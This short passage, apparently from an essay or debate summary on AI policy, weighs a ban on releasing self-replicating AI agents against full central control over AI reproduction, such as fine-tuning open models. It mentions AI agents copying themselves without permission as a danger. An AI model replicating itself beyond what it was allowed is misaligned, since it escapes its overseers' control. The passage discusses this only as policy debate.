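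Both sides support a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild, although Boudry thinks current techniques are not close to producing the danger. Such a ban would rule out little of value, since few useful products need to copy themselves without permission. Complete central control over AI reproduction would restrict far more, including a student fine-tuning an open model for a school project, and the possibility of a catastrophe doesn't by itself show that the extra restriction would prevent one.
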